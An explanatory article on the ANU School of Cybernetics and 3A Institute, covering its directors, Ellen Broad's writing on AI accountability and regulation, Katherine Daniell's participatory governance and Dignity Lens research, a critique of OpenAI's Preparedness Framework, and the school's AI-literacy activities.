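# Staff and leadership of the ANU School of Cybernetics and 3A Institute

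## The institute, the school and their directors

The School of Cybernetics is a teaching and research school of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It grew out of the 3A Institute, which the anthropologist Genevieve Bell set up at the university in 2017 to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) could enter the physical world safely. Bell directed the school from 2021 until the end of 2023, then left to run the university as Vice-Chancellor. Katherine Daniell, an engineer and policy researcher who had been at the institute since its early days, took over the school in March 2024 and was still its director in September 2026.

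Cybernetics is the study of how systems of people, machines and environments steer themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, so the result of each action guides the next. The word entered English in the 1940s, when the first large electronic computers appeared. It comes from the Greek *kybernētēs*, which ANU's *What is Cybernetics?* (2022) translates as "those who steer or govern". In an interview for that article, Daniell applies the idea well beyond electronics, to examples including the steam engine, the telegraph line that crossed Australia in the nineteenth century, and the Aboriginal fish traps at Brewarrina and Budj Bim. She calls Indigenous peoples Australia's first cyberneticists because they have always thought about people, technology and land together.

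Daniell's account of climate policy shows more clearly what a cyberneticist would do day to day. An engineer might ask how much carbon a new hydropower scheme or battery saves. A cybernetic study would also look for the groups and environments that the designers left out of their plan. Poorly designed water and electricity systems that reward people for using less can widen the gap between rich and poor households or between women and men. This definition is broad enough to cover almost anything whose parts affect one another, and the school spent much of its early effort explaining its subject to outsiders.

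### A branch of engineering without a name

Bell took a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Stanford and joined the chipmaker Intel in 1998, where she became a vice president in 2014 and a senior fellow in 2015, according to the university's magazine, ANU Reporter. In 2017 she returned to Australia to establish what the magazine calls the university's first innovation institute. She founded it with Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, by the reporter Brandon How, dates the founding to September 2017.

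The three As are autonomy, agency and assurance. Roughly, autonomy concerns whether a machine can act without a person giving each instruction, agency concerns how much freedom it has to act and who sets the limits, and assurance concerns how anyone can be confident that it is safe. All three apply to cyber-physical systems, such as drones and self-driving cars, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. According to *Professor Genevieve Bell AO*, a biography of Bell from the public service association IPAA ACT, the institute's mission was to build a new branch of engineering that would bring AI-enabled cyber-physical systems into wide use safely, sustainably and responsibly.

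The founders stressed that their new branch of engineering had no name. *Australian National University*, a page on the website of Australasian Dance Collective, a dance company that worked with the school, describes the school and includes the line "We don't know what this new type of engineering will be called yet." It then presents cybernetics as the approach to take. So the project, which set out to found a discipline, partly revived one from the 1940s. This shift began before the school existed. The one-year postgraduate degree that the institute started teaching in 2019 was already called the Master of Applied Cybernetics. Daniell was its first convenor and ran it until 2022.

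### From institute to school

The school opened at the start of 2021, but OpenGov Asia dates its official launch to 29 November 2022. This gap is one reason accounts of the school's age differ. The university's Chancellor, Julie Bishop, later spoke of a school that "launched successfully in 2021, during the disruption of COVID", although she had cut the ribbon in late 2022. The 2021 date is the better one for when work began. In *Moving to the School of Cybernetics*, a post from May 2021, an ANU computer scientist announced a transfer to the new school from July to lead a team designing educational experiences, with Bell as director.

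By the launch, the school offered the master's degree and a doctoral programme, and the 3A Institute had become part of it. Brunswick Review's *The Cyberneticist* (2023) describes the school as the university's first new school in at least 40 years.

The speeches at the launch show that cybernetics was still open to different interpretations. Bishop summed it up as "an understanding and transformation of society through technological development", which makes technology the cause of the transformation. The university's explainer, dated the same day as the launch, rejects that view and treats technology as one part of society among others. Bell's version was closer to the explainer's. She told How that the systems worth studying always include the human, the ecological and the technical, and that most analysis had stopped at individuals, economies or governments without reaching the level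 of the system. As an example, she said few Australians had thought about supply chains until the chains stopped during the pandemic. She also conceded that cybernetics practitioners needed to get better at measurement, and even an obvious quantity such as throughput (how long something takes to get from one point in a system to another) is harder to measure in practice than it sounds.

ANU groups its schools into colleges, and the school has stayed in the same college, which has changed its name twice. It was the College of Engineering and Computer Science when the school began, and had become the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics by the launch. Bell was then both director of the school and interim dean of the college. She had become interim dean in 2022 at the request of Brian Schmidt, then Vice-Chancellor.

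The school is now part of the College of Systems and Society. ANU's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, lists the college's other members: the schools of computing and engineering, the Fenner School of Environment and Society, the Mathematical Sciences Institute and a national centre for the public awareness of science. ANU Reporter's *New dean appointed to lead the ANU College of Systems and Society* notes that the dean, Professor Quigley, came from Data61, where he had been deputy director. His appointment restores a personal link with Data61, which was the institute's founding partner.

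### Who followed Bell

ANU's governing council chose Bell as the university's thirteenth Vice-Chancellor, starting on 1 January 2024. She was the first woman in the post. Her directorship therefore ended at the end of 2023, and ANU's research portal lists it as 2021 to 2023.

Daniell did not start until 25 March, which left a gap of twelve weeks. An Acting Director, whose identity remains unclear, filled it. In ANU School of Cybernetics' *6 months in the Director's chair* (2024), Daniell praised the leadership team for "keeping the school going whilst we had an Acting Director", but did not name the person. The notice of her appointment, ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024), does not mention the gap and describes the role as handed over from Bell.

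Sources differ on Daniell's title. The notice of March 2024 says that she "has been appointed School Director" for a two-year term. The interview six months later calls her Interim Director, under a subtitle that calls her Director, and dates the interim appointment to March. ANU School of Cybernetics news from July 2024 already calls her Director, so she almost certainly had one appointment described in two ways, rather than an interim post followed by a promotion. "Interim" may have reflected the fixed term, though neither the notice nor the interview explains it.

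University web pages have prolonged the confusion, apparently because nobody updates them all at once. ANU's *Professor Katherine Daniell*, a profile on the site of one of its institutes, has "Interim Director" in the heading and "Director" in the first line of the text, and still lists her as research lead of the 3A Institute. The research portal's page on the school places it in the old college, beside a list of staff engagements that runs to November 2026. *Dist. Professor Genevieve Bell* (2023), a biography from ATSE, a national academy of engineers and technologists, lists Bell as the school's director but notes that this was correct on 1 June 2023. A dated news item is better evidence of who holds the post than an undated profile.

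Daniell's two-year term ran out in March 2026, but she was still director that September. On 4 September the ANU School of Cybernetics ran a story about her under the headline "Cybernetics director elected to global system research role". Her staff profile, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, also lists her as Director without qualification. Either her term was extended or renewed, or she carried on without a formal announcement. The school's news from mid-June to early November 2026 mentions no extension, new appointment or successor.

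### The deputies, and a change of emphasis

Andrew Meares was deputy director around the time of the handover. Future Women's *Andrew Meares*, a speaker's biography, lists him in that role and as leader of a group called Cybernetic Futures. He was a photojournalist at *The Sydney Morning Herald* for almost three decades, won a Walkley award (Australia's main prize for journalism) and was president of the federal parliamentary press gallery. He then advised the Leader of the Opposition before joining ANU in 2019. At the school he convened the master's programme and was lead curator of a 2022 exhibition on the history of Australian cybernetics. His academic rank later became part of the dispute over how the school makes appointments.

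By 2026 Matthew Holt was Deputy Director, the title given for him in the September job advertisement. Australian Literary Studies' *Matthew Holt* describes him as an associate professor who works on the history and theory of AI, cybernetics and the design sciences. He was previously the school's Associate Director (Education), according to AICD's *Matthew Holt*. It is unclear whether Holt replaced Meares or serves beside him. ANU's research portal still lists Meares as Deputy Director, but the latest entry on that page dates from August 2025.

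Daniell said that during her first six months the school had moved from concentrating on explaining "what is cybernetics" to "getting comfortable with 'how we can use cybernetics'". She presented her appointment from inside the school as a way to keep it stable, and described leadership as spread among all the staff. In August 2024 the school held one retreat for its doctoral students and their supervisors and another for its staff, the second partly to settle strategy. She said the hardest part of the job was aligning the school, both internally and with the college and university.

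The school was interviewing its own director, so the interview is better evidence of what Daniell wanted to emphasise than of what her colleagues experienced. Later records support the turn towards use. In 2025 staff ran two-day courses on leading with AI for Telstra, the telecommunications company, and for Services Australia, the federal agency that pays welfare benefits. The 2026 job advertisement mentions such courses alongside the master's degree. In the advertisement, the school aims to raise "sustainable funding for ANU" and to "Establish Cybernetics in Australia", but a new branch of engineering is not among its listed aims. The advertised post, in emerging technology and social robotics, is still close to the 3A Institute's original subject, which was how to design, deploy and eventually retire autonomous machines responsibly.

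### Bell after the school

Bell resigned as Vice-Chancellor on 11 September 2025, after less than two years in the role. In a statement that Bishop (2025) passed on to staff and students in *Message from the Chancellor*, Bell wrote that the university needed a solid financial, cultural and operational foundation, that achieving one had been difficult, and that she did not want to stand in the way of the university thriving.

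Pressure on Bell had been building for months. According to AAP's *University vice chancellor steps down amid PR crisis*, she had led a restructure, Renew ANU, that aimed to save about $250 million and included forced redundancies, and staff at a meeting in the university's concert hall cheered the news that she was going. Brookes's *Genevieve Bell relents* adds allegations about the treatment of staff. It also cites a report on the university's governance, released that same week, in which most of those consulted wanted a complete overhaul of the leadership. Opponents of the restructure argued that the university did not need large savings. The governance specialist Hilary Winchester, however, saw the departure as a possible case of politicians interfering in a university that is supposed to govern itself, according to Times Higher Education's *Removal of ANU v-c 'sets precedent for political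 meddling'* (2025). The provost, Rebekah Brown, took over as interim Vice-Chancellor, and ANU cancelled the forced redundancies.

Bell planned to take leave and then return to the School of Cybernetics as a Distinguished Professor, a senior academic rank with no management duties, but ANU suspended her over allegations of misconduct in connection with a promotion at the school. The university commissioned Jane den Hollander, a former Vice-Chancellor of Deakin University, to investigate. She found on 25 March 2026 that the three allegations were not substantiated, and ANU reinstated Bell the next day, as Future Campus' *The Week That Was* (2026) reported. The press first reported the suspension in mid-April, about three weeks after it had ended. *Another blow to Bell* (2026), in the ANU student newspaper Woroni, gave the impression that the case was still open and stated that Bell "heads"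 the school, which had not been true since 2023. ANU told Future Campus in April 2026 that she remained a distinguished professor at the school and was on study leave.

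## Ellen Broad, "Made by Humans" and the regulation of AI

Ellen Broad joined the 3A Institute in 2019, the year after Melbourne University Press published her book *Made by Humans: The AI Condition*. The book is about who should answer for decisions that people hand over to machines. Broad returned to that question at ANU in essays and a 2022 policy paper on AI regulation.

### From library policy to ANU

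Broad studied law and English literature but has always worked in technology. She ran the Australian Digital Alliance, a group that campaigns on copyright, and in The Hague she managed digital projects and policy for the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions. In London she was head of policy at the Open Data Institute, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. She also advised Elizabeth Truss, then the UK's Environment Secretary. According to Claxton Speakers, a speakers' agency, in this role she helped 35 public bodies publish and maintain their environmental data together.

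Broad returned to Australia in 2016. The author's note to her book *Made by Humans* (2018) describes her as an independent consultant and does not mention ANU, so the book came before her work there. Probably after it was published, she led technical work at Data61 on the Consumer Data Standards, which let Australians securely send their banking, energy or telecommunications data to an organisation they choose. Integrity 20's 2020 event profile, *Ellen Broad*, lists her as a Senior Fellow with the 3A Institute, and by August 2022 she was an associate professor at the school. Claxton Speakers dates the professorship to 2019, but the school did not open until 2021.

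Broad's current position is unclear. AcademicJobs' *Ellen Broad* still listed her as an associate professor in May 2026, but under the college's old name, so the entry may repeat an old profile. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *HDR supervisors*, a list of staff who supervise research degrees, omitted her in September 2026, though this does not prove she had left.

### The argument of the book

Broad starts with people as data, and her first example is the six-word story about unworn baby shoes for sale. Most readers infer that a baby has died, though the shoes may not have fitted. An investigator who already believed the baby had died might search the household's rubbish, count the wine bottles and miss the empty tin of baby formula. The extra data would make a false story more convincing. Broad thinks predictions about people carry the same risk, because at every stage somebody has to decide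 what to record and what it represents.

Statisticians used to take great care over those decisions, partly because collecting data was expensive. Broad worked with British government statisticians on nearly thirty years of household food diaries, which had no questions about alcohol until the early 1990s. The survey's current managers suspect that their predecessors expected housewives to fill in the diaries and assumed the women would not know what their husbands drank. Supermarket loyalty cards are a cheaper source, but they record only what people buy, not who eats it.

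Google's attempt to track influenza from search terms went wrong in a similar way, because people's searches were a poor proxy for their illnesses. In 2008 its researchers reported that searches could reveal outbreaks up to two weeks before the usual methods did. At the peak of the 2013 season in the United States, the predictions were out by 140 per cent.

The second part of the book is about the people who design the systems. They choose the data, the type of model and which errors to tolerate. In a system that predicts reoffending, a false positive labels someone as dangerous who would not have reoffended, while a false negative clears someone who later reoffends. Designers can use statistics to estimate the rate of each error, but not to decide which is worse. Setting the threshold is therefore a moral choice, even if no one recognises it as one.

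Broad then turns to accountability. If people chose the data and the design, they cannot blame the computer for a bad result. Scarratt (2019), in *Book Review*, writes that the last part of the book gives government the roles of making rules for automation and setting an example in its own systems. Broad doubts that either will be easy, because automation at best reflects a society's existing problems and at worst amplifies them.

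This last step depends on whether the designer could have foreseen the failure, because we don't usually blame people for failures they couldn't foresee. A designer might object that nobody can check a hundred thousand records. "Made by Humans" partly answers this objection with its account of a set of chest X-rays.

### From an X-ray to a patient

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestXray14, a collection of more than 100,000 chest X-rays labelled with the abnormalities in each. It hoped that other institutions would use the images to teach computers to detect disease. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Adelaide radiologist and machine learning researcher, looked at a random sample of 18 images labelled with atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, and found that seven had the wrong label. He then examined 130 images for each condition and found that some labels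 were much less accurate than the NIH had reported.

The pneumothorax images had a different fault, because they came from patients who were already being treated. Pneumothorax is air in the space around the lung, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and these tubes were visible in the X-rays. A model learns whatever pattern best predicts the label, and a tube is easier to spot than a thin layer of air, so Oakden-Rayner feared that a model trained on these images would learn to find drains instead of pneumothorax.

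Such a model could score well on test images from the same collection, because those patients have drains too. But it would miss air around the lung in a new patient who has no drain, putting that patient at risk.

Broad presents this as a danger that Oakden-Rayner foresaw and does not name a patient who was harmed. The example still supports her step from design to accountability, because a specialist found the fault by looking at a small sample, so a developer who never asked a radiologist could hardly call it unforeseeable. Repairing the data was harder, and the model Oakden-Rayner built to relabel the images did not work.

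### What reviewers praised and missed

The economist John Quiggin called the book "an excellent analysis". In *Will a robot take your job?*, Quiggin (2018) credits Broad with a point he had not noticed, that people had begun to say "algorithm" for what social scientists call a model. An algorithm in the old sense is a procedure that provably gives the right answer, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, whereas a model is a set of assumptions that may be wrong. Social scientists have decades of experience with how models fail.

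Quiggin thought that AI developers were repeating all the same mistakes. One of his examples from the book is a model that rated people with asthma as low risk from pneumonia. They had done well because doctors treated them more intensively, so a hospital that trusted the rating might withhold that care.

Scarratt valued the book's range and its plain introduction to the ethics, but criticised Broad for hardly referring to the academic field of information and computer ethics, which had already worked on concepts such as fairness, and for giving no guide to further reading. AACE's *Book Review* calls the book "startling" and says that it contains further resources. The table of contents supports Scarratt on this point, since it lists notes and an index but no reading list.

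A reader of the blog where Quiggin (2018) posted part of his review made the sharper criticism that Broad had no alternative to offer, because human judgement is also a kind of modelling, only less explicit. Quiggin replied that informal judgement need not dodge the hard questions, whereas people who say "the computer says X" as if that settled the matter do dodge them. In other words, someone should be able to give reasons for a decision. That defends the demand for accountability, but it doesn't show whether people or models make fewer mistakes, and neither can a list of failed models. Another reader mentioned a study in which tired parole boards fell back on keeping prisoners locked up.

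### What has dated since 2018

The book's examples come mostly from systems that did one job, such as labelling an X-ray or scoring an offender. Scarratt wrote in 2019 that a machine able to talk, plan and act across many settings was "a long way off", but general-purpose models now do all of that. Checking the labels in a single data set, as Oakden-Rayner did, is still good practice, but it covers a much smaller share of what can go wrong in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

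The claim that people design the systems also needs some adjustment, because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI and fewer detailed choices trace back to a particular engineer. This has changed since 2018, when Quiggin wrote that the hope of computers improving their own algorithms had proved "almost entirely illusory". People still decide what to build, when to release it and whether to act on its output, and Broad's argument about responsibility now has to rest more on those decisions.

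Her points about data have lasted better. A loyalty card still does not record who ate the food, however capable the model that analyses the data. The question of who answers for an error also remains. Broad (2018) discussed it for records managers in *Who gets held accountable when a facial recognition algorithm fails?*, published the same year as the book. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* opens with the case of Angela Lipps, whom police in Tennessee arrested in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She was in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

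### From biased data to whole systems

While at the institute, Broad wrote two essays for the magazine Inside Story that connect the book to the policy paper. The first, published in January 2020, was about facial recognition and followed the news that Clearview AI had gathered people's photographs from the internet without asking. Its subheading includes a call to "think carefully about this technology's impacts". By 2022 Broad had a firmer position on some uses, and hoped for a complete ban on facial recognition in schools and universities.

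The second essay, *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021), reviews a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, who held that no existing method could produce general intelligence. His evidence came largely from language. For example, Google Translate put "the box is in the pen" into French using the word for a writing pen, though a box does not fit inside one. Broad found this persuasive but noted that Larson treated the pen error as a technical limit and barely touched on social bias. The same software turned a female doctor into a male one because, in both cases, it produced the most likely wording based on the text it had learned from. Broad replied that both are "engineering problems that engineers must grapple with".

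This goes a little further than the book, where Broad asked who should answer for a biased system. Here she adds that a biased system is a faulty product, so its engineers cannot leave the matter to ethicists. She also suggests that AI might draw on "more relational, embedded" ways of knowing, which is close to the school's language. Other parts of the essay are out of date. Current language models have no trouble with the box and the pen, and the fear of superintelligent AI, which Broad placed in "another era", is still common in 2026.

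### Dropping the term "artificial intelligence"

In *We need to let go of regulating 'artificial intelligence'*, published by the technology policy site InnovationAus in August 2022, Broad (2022) hoped that people would stop talking about "AI regulation" by 2030. She expected regulation to continue, but thought people would find more precise names for the things they regulate. "AI" covers spam filters, chatbots, robots and facial recognition, and a concern about one rarely applies to the others. She cited the Center on Privacy & Technology, an American research centre that had stopped using the term in March 2022 because it hid what the products do.

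Broad's main argument is an analogy with electricity. Early enthusiasts sold electric shocks as a cure for blindness and cancer. Most of the treatments were quackery, but some of the research eventually led to the pacemaker and the bionic ear. Early electrical equipment also caught fire and killed people, and societies developed licensed trades, safety standards and energy regulators. Nobody today would expect one set of rules to cover both house wiring and medical device design. Broad concludes that the much-criticised "patchwork" of AI rules is a sign that expertise is growing in different fields, and that replacing it with a single set of rules would slow that growth.

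Broad uses Clearview as an example of patchwork regulation. The company had collected more than three billion photographs and sold access to police forces. The UK's privacy regulator fined it £7.5 million, Australia's found that it had breached national privacy rules, and in the United States it agreed to stop selling to private companies. Broad applies Bell's summary of cybernetics, that a system's output becomes its future input. In her account, Clearview's conduct provoked the investigations and bans that then limited what it could do. The regulation still left a large gap, because Clearview kept its American police customers.

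Broad makes three modest proposals in the paper: research grants for making AI systems safer and easier to verify, a body like the former US Office of Technology Assessment to assess new technologies for government, and more training for the people who manage AI systems.

### Can a law do without a definition?

A law needs a defined scope so that companies know whether it applies to them and courts can decide whether it does. Legislators who refuse to define AI may leave both uncertain. HTI, a technology institute at the University of Technology Sydney, and e61, an economic research institute, argue that uncertainty about regulation leads firms to experiment less and adopt AI more slowly. Broad anticipated part of this problem, warning that Australia could spend a decade on definitions and that the delay would suit those "who benefit from inaction". Her warning is a reason to avoid arguing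 over what AI is, but it doesn't show how to write a law without settling that question.

A better reply is that a law can define its scope by a particular technology and its use. Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* backs a model law of this kind, which would not need to define AI in general. A law can also define its scope without referring to technology. Australia's privacy law applied to Clearview without any AI statute, and Biometric Update's *Law blocking use of Clearview's facial recognition in Australia could be reconsidered* notes that a tribunal confirmed this in 2023. The call for certainty is also compatible with Broad's position, because the two institutes' paper, summarised in UTS's *Australia needs regulatory certainty for artificial intelligence* (2025), favours technology-neutral rules over detailed controls on AI.

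Government policy has moved between the two approaches. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) responds to a proposal for mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings, which would have needed definitions of "AI" and "high-risk". *The right approach to AI regulation*, from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, instead starts with how people use a system, then considers whether existing rules cover it, and leaves new rules until last. In late 2026, Australia still appears to have no general AI law and to rely mainly on existing rules, such as privacy and consumer protection laws.

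I think Broad's approach works best for systems with a narrow purpose. Her own history of electricity includes standard plugs and wattages, which apply in hospitals and houses alike, and general-purpose AI models may need similar common rules. Broad published the paper less than four months before the release of ChatGPT. One model can now give medical advice, write software and screen job applicants. A separate rule for each use would bind the hospital or the employer but could miss the company that trained the model.

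## What Katherine Daniell and other staff have done on AI

Katherine Daniell's work is more about who takes part when an organisation designs or governs a system, whereas Broad wrote mostly about the rules governments set for AI. Daniell trained in engineering, arts and public policy, and much of her career has been about water. According to her ANU profile, she edits the *Australasian Journal of Water Resources* and sits on an expert panel for the Murray-Darling Basin Authority, which oversees Australia's largest river system.

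### From rivers to algorithms

In participatory governance, the people affected by a public decision take part in making it through a structured process. Suppose farmers, towns and wetlands depend on the same river. An organiser works out who has a stake in the river and brings them or their representatives together. They describe how they think the river works, often by drawing a shared diagram or building a simple model with an engineer, and find out where they disagree about the facts. They agree on what a good result would be, suggest measures and test them against several possible futures, such as a ten-year drought. Then they choose or recommend a plan, and ideally someone checks later whether the process changed anything.

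In a participatory process, people help define the problem before there is a draft, whereas in an ordinary consultation an agency writes a draft and asks for comments. Participation takes longer, the organiser still chooses whom to invite, and a minister may ignore the result. These weaknesses fall within Daniell's research interests, which the ANU School of Cybernetics lists as including power and politics in policy change and the evaluation of participatory processes.

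The same approach can apply to an AI system if its developers involve the affected people before choosing the data and deciding which errors to tolerate. But while it is usually possible to list who depends on a river, it is harder to list everyone affected by a widely used AI model, because some of them have never heard of it. Water management and AI sometimes overlap, and in 2023 ANU hosted a French-Australian workshop on how algorithms could help to run rivers, irrigation districts and water storages.

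Daniell has done much of her AI research with Lorenn Ruster, whose doctorate she helped supervise. In a 2022 talk, they argued for extending algorithmic impact assessments, which organisations use to examine an algorithm's likely effects, "beyond mitigating harms". The University of Notre Dame Australia's *Dr Lorenn Ruster* lists the talk among her publications.

### A Dignity Lens for a grant classifier

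The Dignity Lens is a tool for examining how each decision behind an AI system affects people's dignity. Ruster developed it in 2021, during her master's degree, with Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact. They define dignity in terms of people's inherent value and vulnerability. They also use Donna Hicks's ten elements of dignity, which include acceptance of identity, recognition and the benefit of the doubt.

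The dignity lens is a way to examine how an organisation prevents violations of dignity, remedies them and actively promotes dignity. In the Centre for Public Impact's examples for AI, complying with privacy law is prevention, letting people contest an AI's decision is a remedy, and involving affected people in the design is promotion. The last example is close to Daniell's participatory governance. Ruster and Snow first applied the lens to government documents on AI ethics from Australia, Canada and the UK. *Looking at government AI Ethics instruments through a dignity lens* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2021) reports that governments concentrated on protection and did much less to promote dignity.

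The 2022 study applied the lens to a real algorithm, CLASSIEfier, which sorts the text of grant records into categories so that funders can see how much money goes to each sector, place and group of beneficiaries. Paola Oliva-Altamirano, a data scientist who trained in astrophysics, had built it for SmartyGrants, an Australian platform for managing grants. The platform's database held more than 1.5 million grants, and a systematic error in the sorting could make a neglected group look well funded.

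Oliva-Altamirano wanted to know whether her team had done everything it could to make the tool ethical. She and Ruster reviewed the team's decisions, matched each one to Hicks's elements and to a stage of development, and marked whether it protected dignity, promoted it, or both. Daniell co-wrote the conference paper on the test with them.

Through the exercise, the team found elements of dignity it had not considered and gained a common language for arguing about priorities. In her own account, included in *The ethics of automated classification* (Ruster 2022), Oliva-Altamirano reports that the team had to ask "the dignity of whom?", because a decision can affect the user, the owner of the data, the people described in it and the developer differently. She also thought the work would have gone faster if the team had used the lens from the start.

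The study's main limit was that the team had already made its decisions. SmartyGrants' *The ethics of automated classification* lists benefits such as greater confidence and better documentation, but these are the team's own impressions and don't show that the classifier treated anyone better. The people judging the lens were its inventor and a developer who had been looking for an ethical framework.

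Rueda and colleagues add a philosophical objection, arguing that dignity is too complex, ambiguous and open to biased use to be of much help in AI ethics. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, accept many of their points but reply that making the term precise is neither difficult nor onerous. Hicks's ten elements make it more precise, but they don't settle what to do when one person's dignity conflicts with another's, the difficulty Oliva-Altamirano ran into.

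### From a single test to daily practice

For her doctorate, Ruster worked with five entrepreneurial organisations that wanted to use AI responsibly. One was a start-up of three or four people who worried about making ethical promises they could not keep. She spent about 18 months helping them decide which commitments were realistic and how to live up to them. She also tried out ways for developers to keep reflecting on their commitments, including by using language models while writing code.

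SmartyGrants continued to use the lens. In her thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reports that a seven-person data science team has built the lens into its operations. She explains in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026) that the team has a wiki page on the lens and adds reviews to its task-tracking software. *The Dignity Lens* (2025), a journal article by Ruster, Oliva-Altamirano and Daniell, describes how the tool developed across three organisations.

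Schulz (2026) reports in *SmartyGrants a case study in keeping AI tools human* that SmartyGrants staff can now delay a release if necessary, which may be the most important change there. Oliva-Altamirano told a webinar that ethics becomes superficial when people run out of time. A review is likely to become superficial too if it cannot delay a release.

All of this evidence comes from willing organisations, and Ruster says they were not building high-risk products such as medical devices. It shows that a small team can keep the practice going for several years, but gives little idea of what would happen in a company whose managers did not want to slow down. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists organisational culture and a lack of power to act among the common barriers.

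### Who can overrule a safety test?

Daniell and Ruster took up the question of power in a study of OpenAI with four co-authors. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) examined the policy that OpenAI published in April 2025 for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models.

The paper used affordance theory, which deals with what an object makes possible and for whom. For example, a locked gate refuses entry, while a sign only requests that people keep out. The paper sorted the policy's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow a safety measure, and treated only demands and refusals as impossible to work around. It also compared the policy with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of AI risks in 24 categories.

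They found that the policy requests some systematic evaluation in three of the 24 categories and some research in three more, but concluded that it demands no evaluation. OpenAI's priorities were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the internal safety advisory group, decides on resources and can reject the group's recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions.

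The clauses on the chief executive's powers are the best evidence in the study, because they are OpenAI's own words. The finding that nothing in the policy is a demand depends more on the study's method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the policy is materially only a PDF file, and by that standard almost any voluntary policy would fail. They also conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They base this conclusion partly on OpenAI's decision to drop the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role, but dropping a label might permit a release without encouraging it. Because the study analyses a document, it cannot show how OpenAI behaves.

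This is the closest that Daniell's work comes to research on AI safety, but it is not technical. Technical safety researchers train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings and build systems to contain them. Daniell and her co-authors study who decides whether to run such tests and who can overrule the results. Their methods could not reveal whether a model was deceiving its testers. Most of the school's other work on AI also concerns the people and institutions around the models.

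### Daniell's international work

*Artificial Intelligence for People*, a report by the ANU School of Cybernetics and AFRAN for the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, has the same emphasis. AFRAN is an association for French-Australian research, and Daniell was its president as well as the school's director. Sarah Vallée, a French AI specialist on secondment to the school, coordinated the report, and Daniell gave input and advice. It covers three of the summit's five themes: AI in the public interest, work, and innovation and culture. It leaves out global governance and trust in AI, which included safe and secure systems.

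Most of the report consists of case studies. In one, a contractor fitted 30,000 of Canberra's 83,000 streetlights with controls that dimmed or brightened them as needed. The six-month trial cut carbon emissions by 1,085 tonnes. The report recommends starting development from actual needs, giving Indigenous communities a larger part in design, and surveying Australian workers about how AI affects their working conditions. It also proposes a marketplace where artists and cultural institutions could license their work for AI training. The recommendations are broad, and the case studies illustrate them more than test them.

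Daniell is also on the advisory council for the World Economic Forum's annual list of ten emerging technologies. In June 2025 she spoke about that year's list at the Forum's Annual Meeting of the New Champions. The list's themes included trust and safety in a connected world, biotechnology, energy and industrial sustainability, so AI was only part of it.

Daniell was elected to a global research role in September 2026, probably at the International Federation for Systems Research (IFSR), which has a profile of her on its website. Neither the profile nor the headline from the ANU School of Cybernetics includes the name of the post. IFSR represents more than 50 organisations with over 30,000 researchers and practitioners.

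### Indigenous protocols, novels and libraries

Angie Abdilla, a professor at the school, works on how Indigenous knowledge could guide the design of AI. Her main work on the subject is *Out of the Black Box: Indigenous Protocols for AI* (2021), which she wrote with Megan Kelleher, Rick Shaw and Tyson Yunkaporta. The school drew on it in its 2024 response to the government's proposal for mandatory guardrails on AI. The school asked that Indigenous people lead any project that uses their traditional knowledge, and that the project include rigorous consultation with their communities. It also wanted policy to centre on Country, an Aboriginal concept that joins land, water and sky with society, and environmental damage to be considered in deciding which AI systems are high-risk.

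Abdilla also contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI by more than 100 writers from 30 countries, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025).

Chris Danta, a literary scholar, traces the fear of AI to nineteenth-century writers who imagined machines evolving, among them Samuel Butler and George Eliot. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed its advanced machines for fear that they would come to dominate people. Danta's account may explain why the fear takes this form, but the fear's age doesn't make it unreasonable. He also published an essay, "Dear AI Reader", in 2025.

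Alexandra Zafiroglu, an anthropologist who spent 15 years at Intel and is now an honorary professor at the school, looked to libraries as a model for AI design. Library indexes influenced how internet search works, and in *Custodians and Midwives* the school and the National Library of Australia considered what else AI designers could learn from libraries. A library also depends on the people who decide what to keep and how to describe it, and the project included those relationships as part of the system. Zafiroglu presented the project, a thought experiment, at the National Library's *Science Week with the ANU School of Cybernetics* in 2022.

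Maia Gould works on how organisations adopt AI and on AI literacy, the understanding people need to use and judge AI systems. In 2021 she, Bell and three colleagues published "Do more data equal more truth?", a journal article that proposed a cybernetic approach to data.

### A language model made of paper

The school's most practical contribution to AI literacy is LLMs Unplugged, a set of activities led by Ben Swift in which people build a small language model by hand. More than 400 people have taken part, from primary school pupils to senior public servants. In a post on longform.social (2025), Swift sets out the main exercise, which goes roughly like this:

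1. The group chooses a short text, such as a children's book.
2. They go through it one pair of neighbouring words at a time and tally each pair on a grid. If "the" appears ten times and "cat" follows it three times, the pair "the cat" gets three marks.
3. They turn the counts into probabilities by dividing the count for each pair by the number of times its first word appears. The probability of "cat" after "the" is 3/10, or 30 per cent.
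4. Someone picks a starting word, which serves as the prompt, and rolls dice to choose the next word. With a ten-sided die, a roll of one, two or three after "the" would give "cat".
5. They write the new word down, find its entries on the grid and roll again, until they have a sentence or two.

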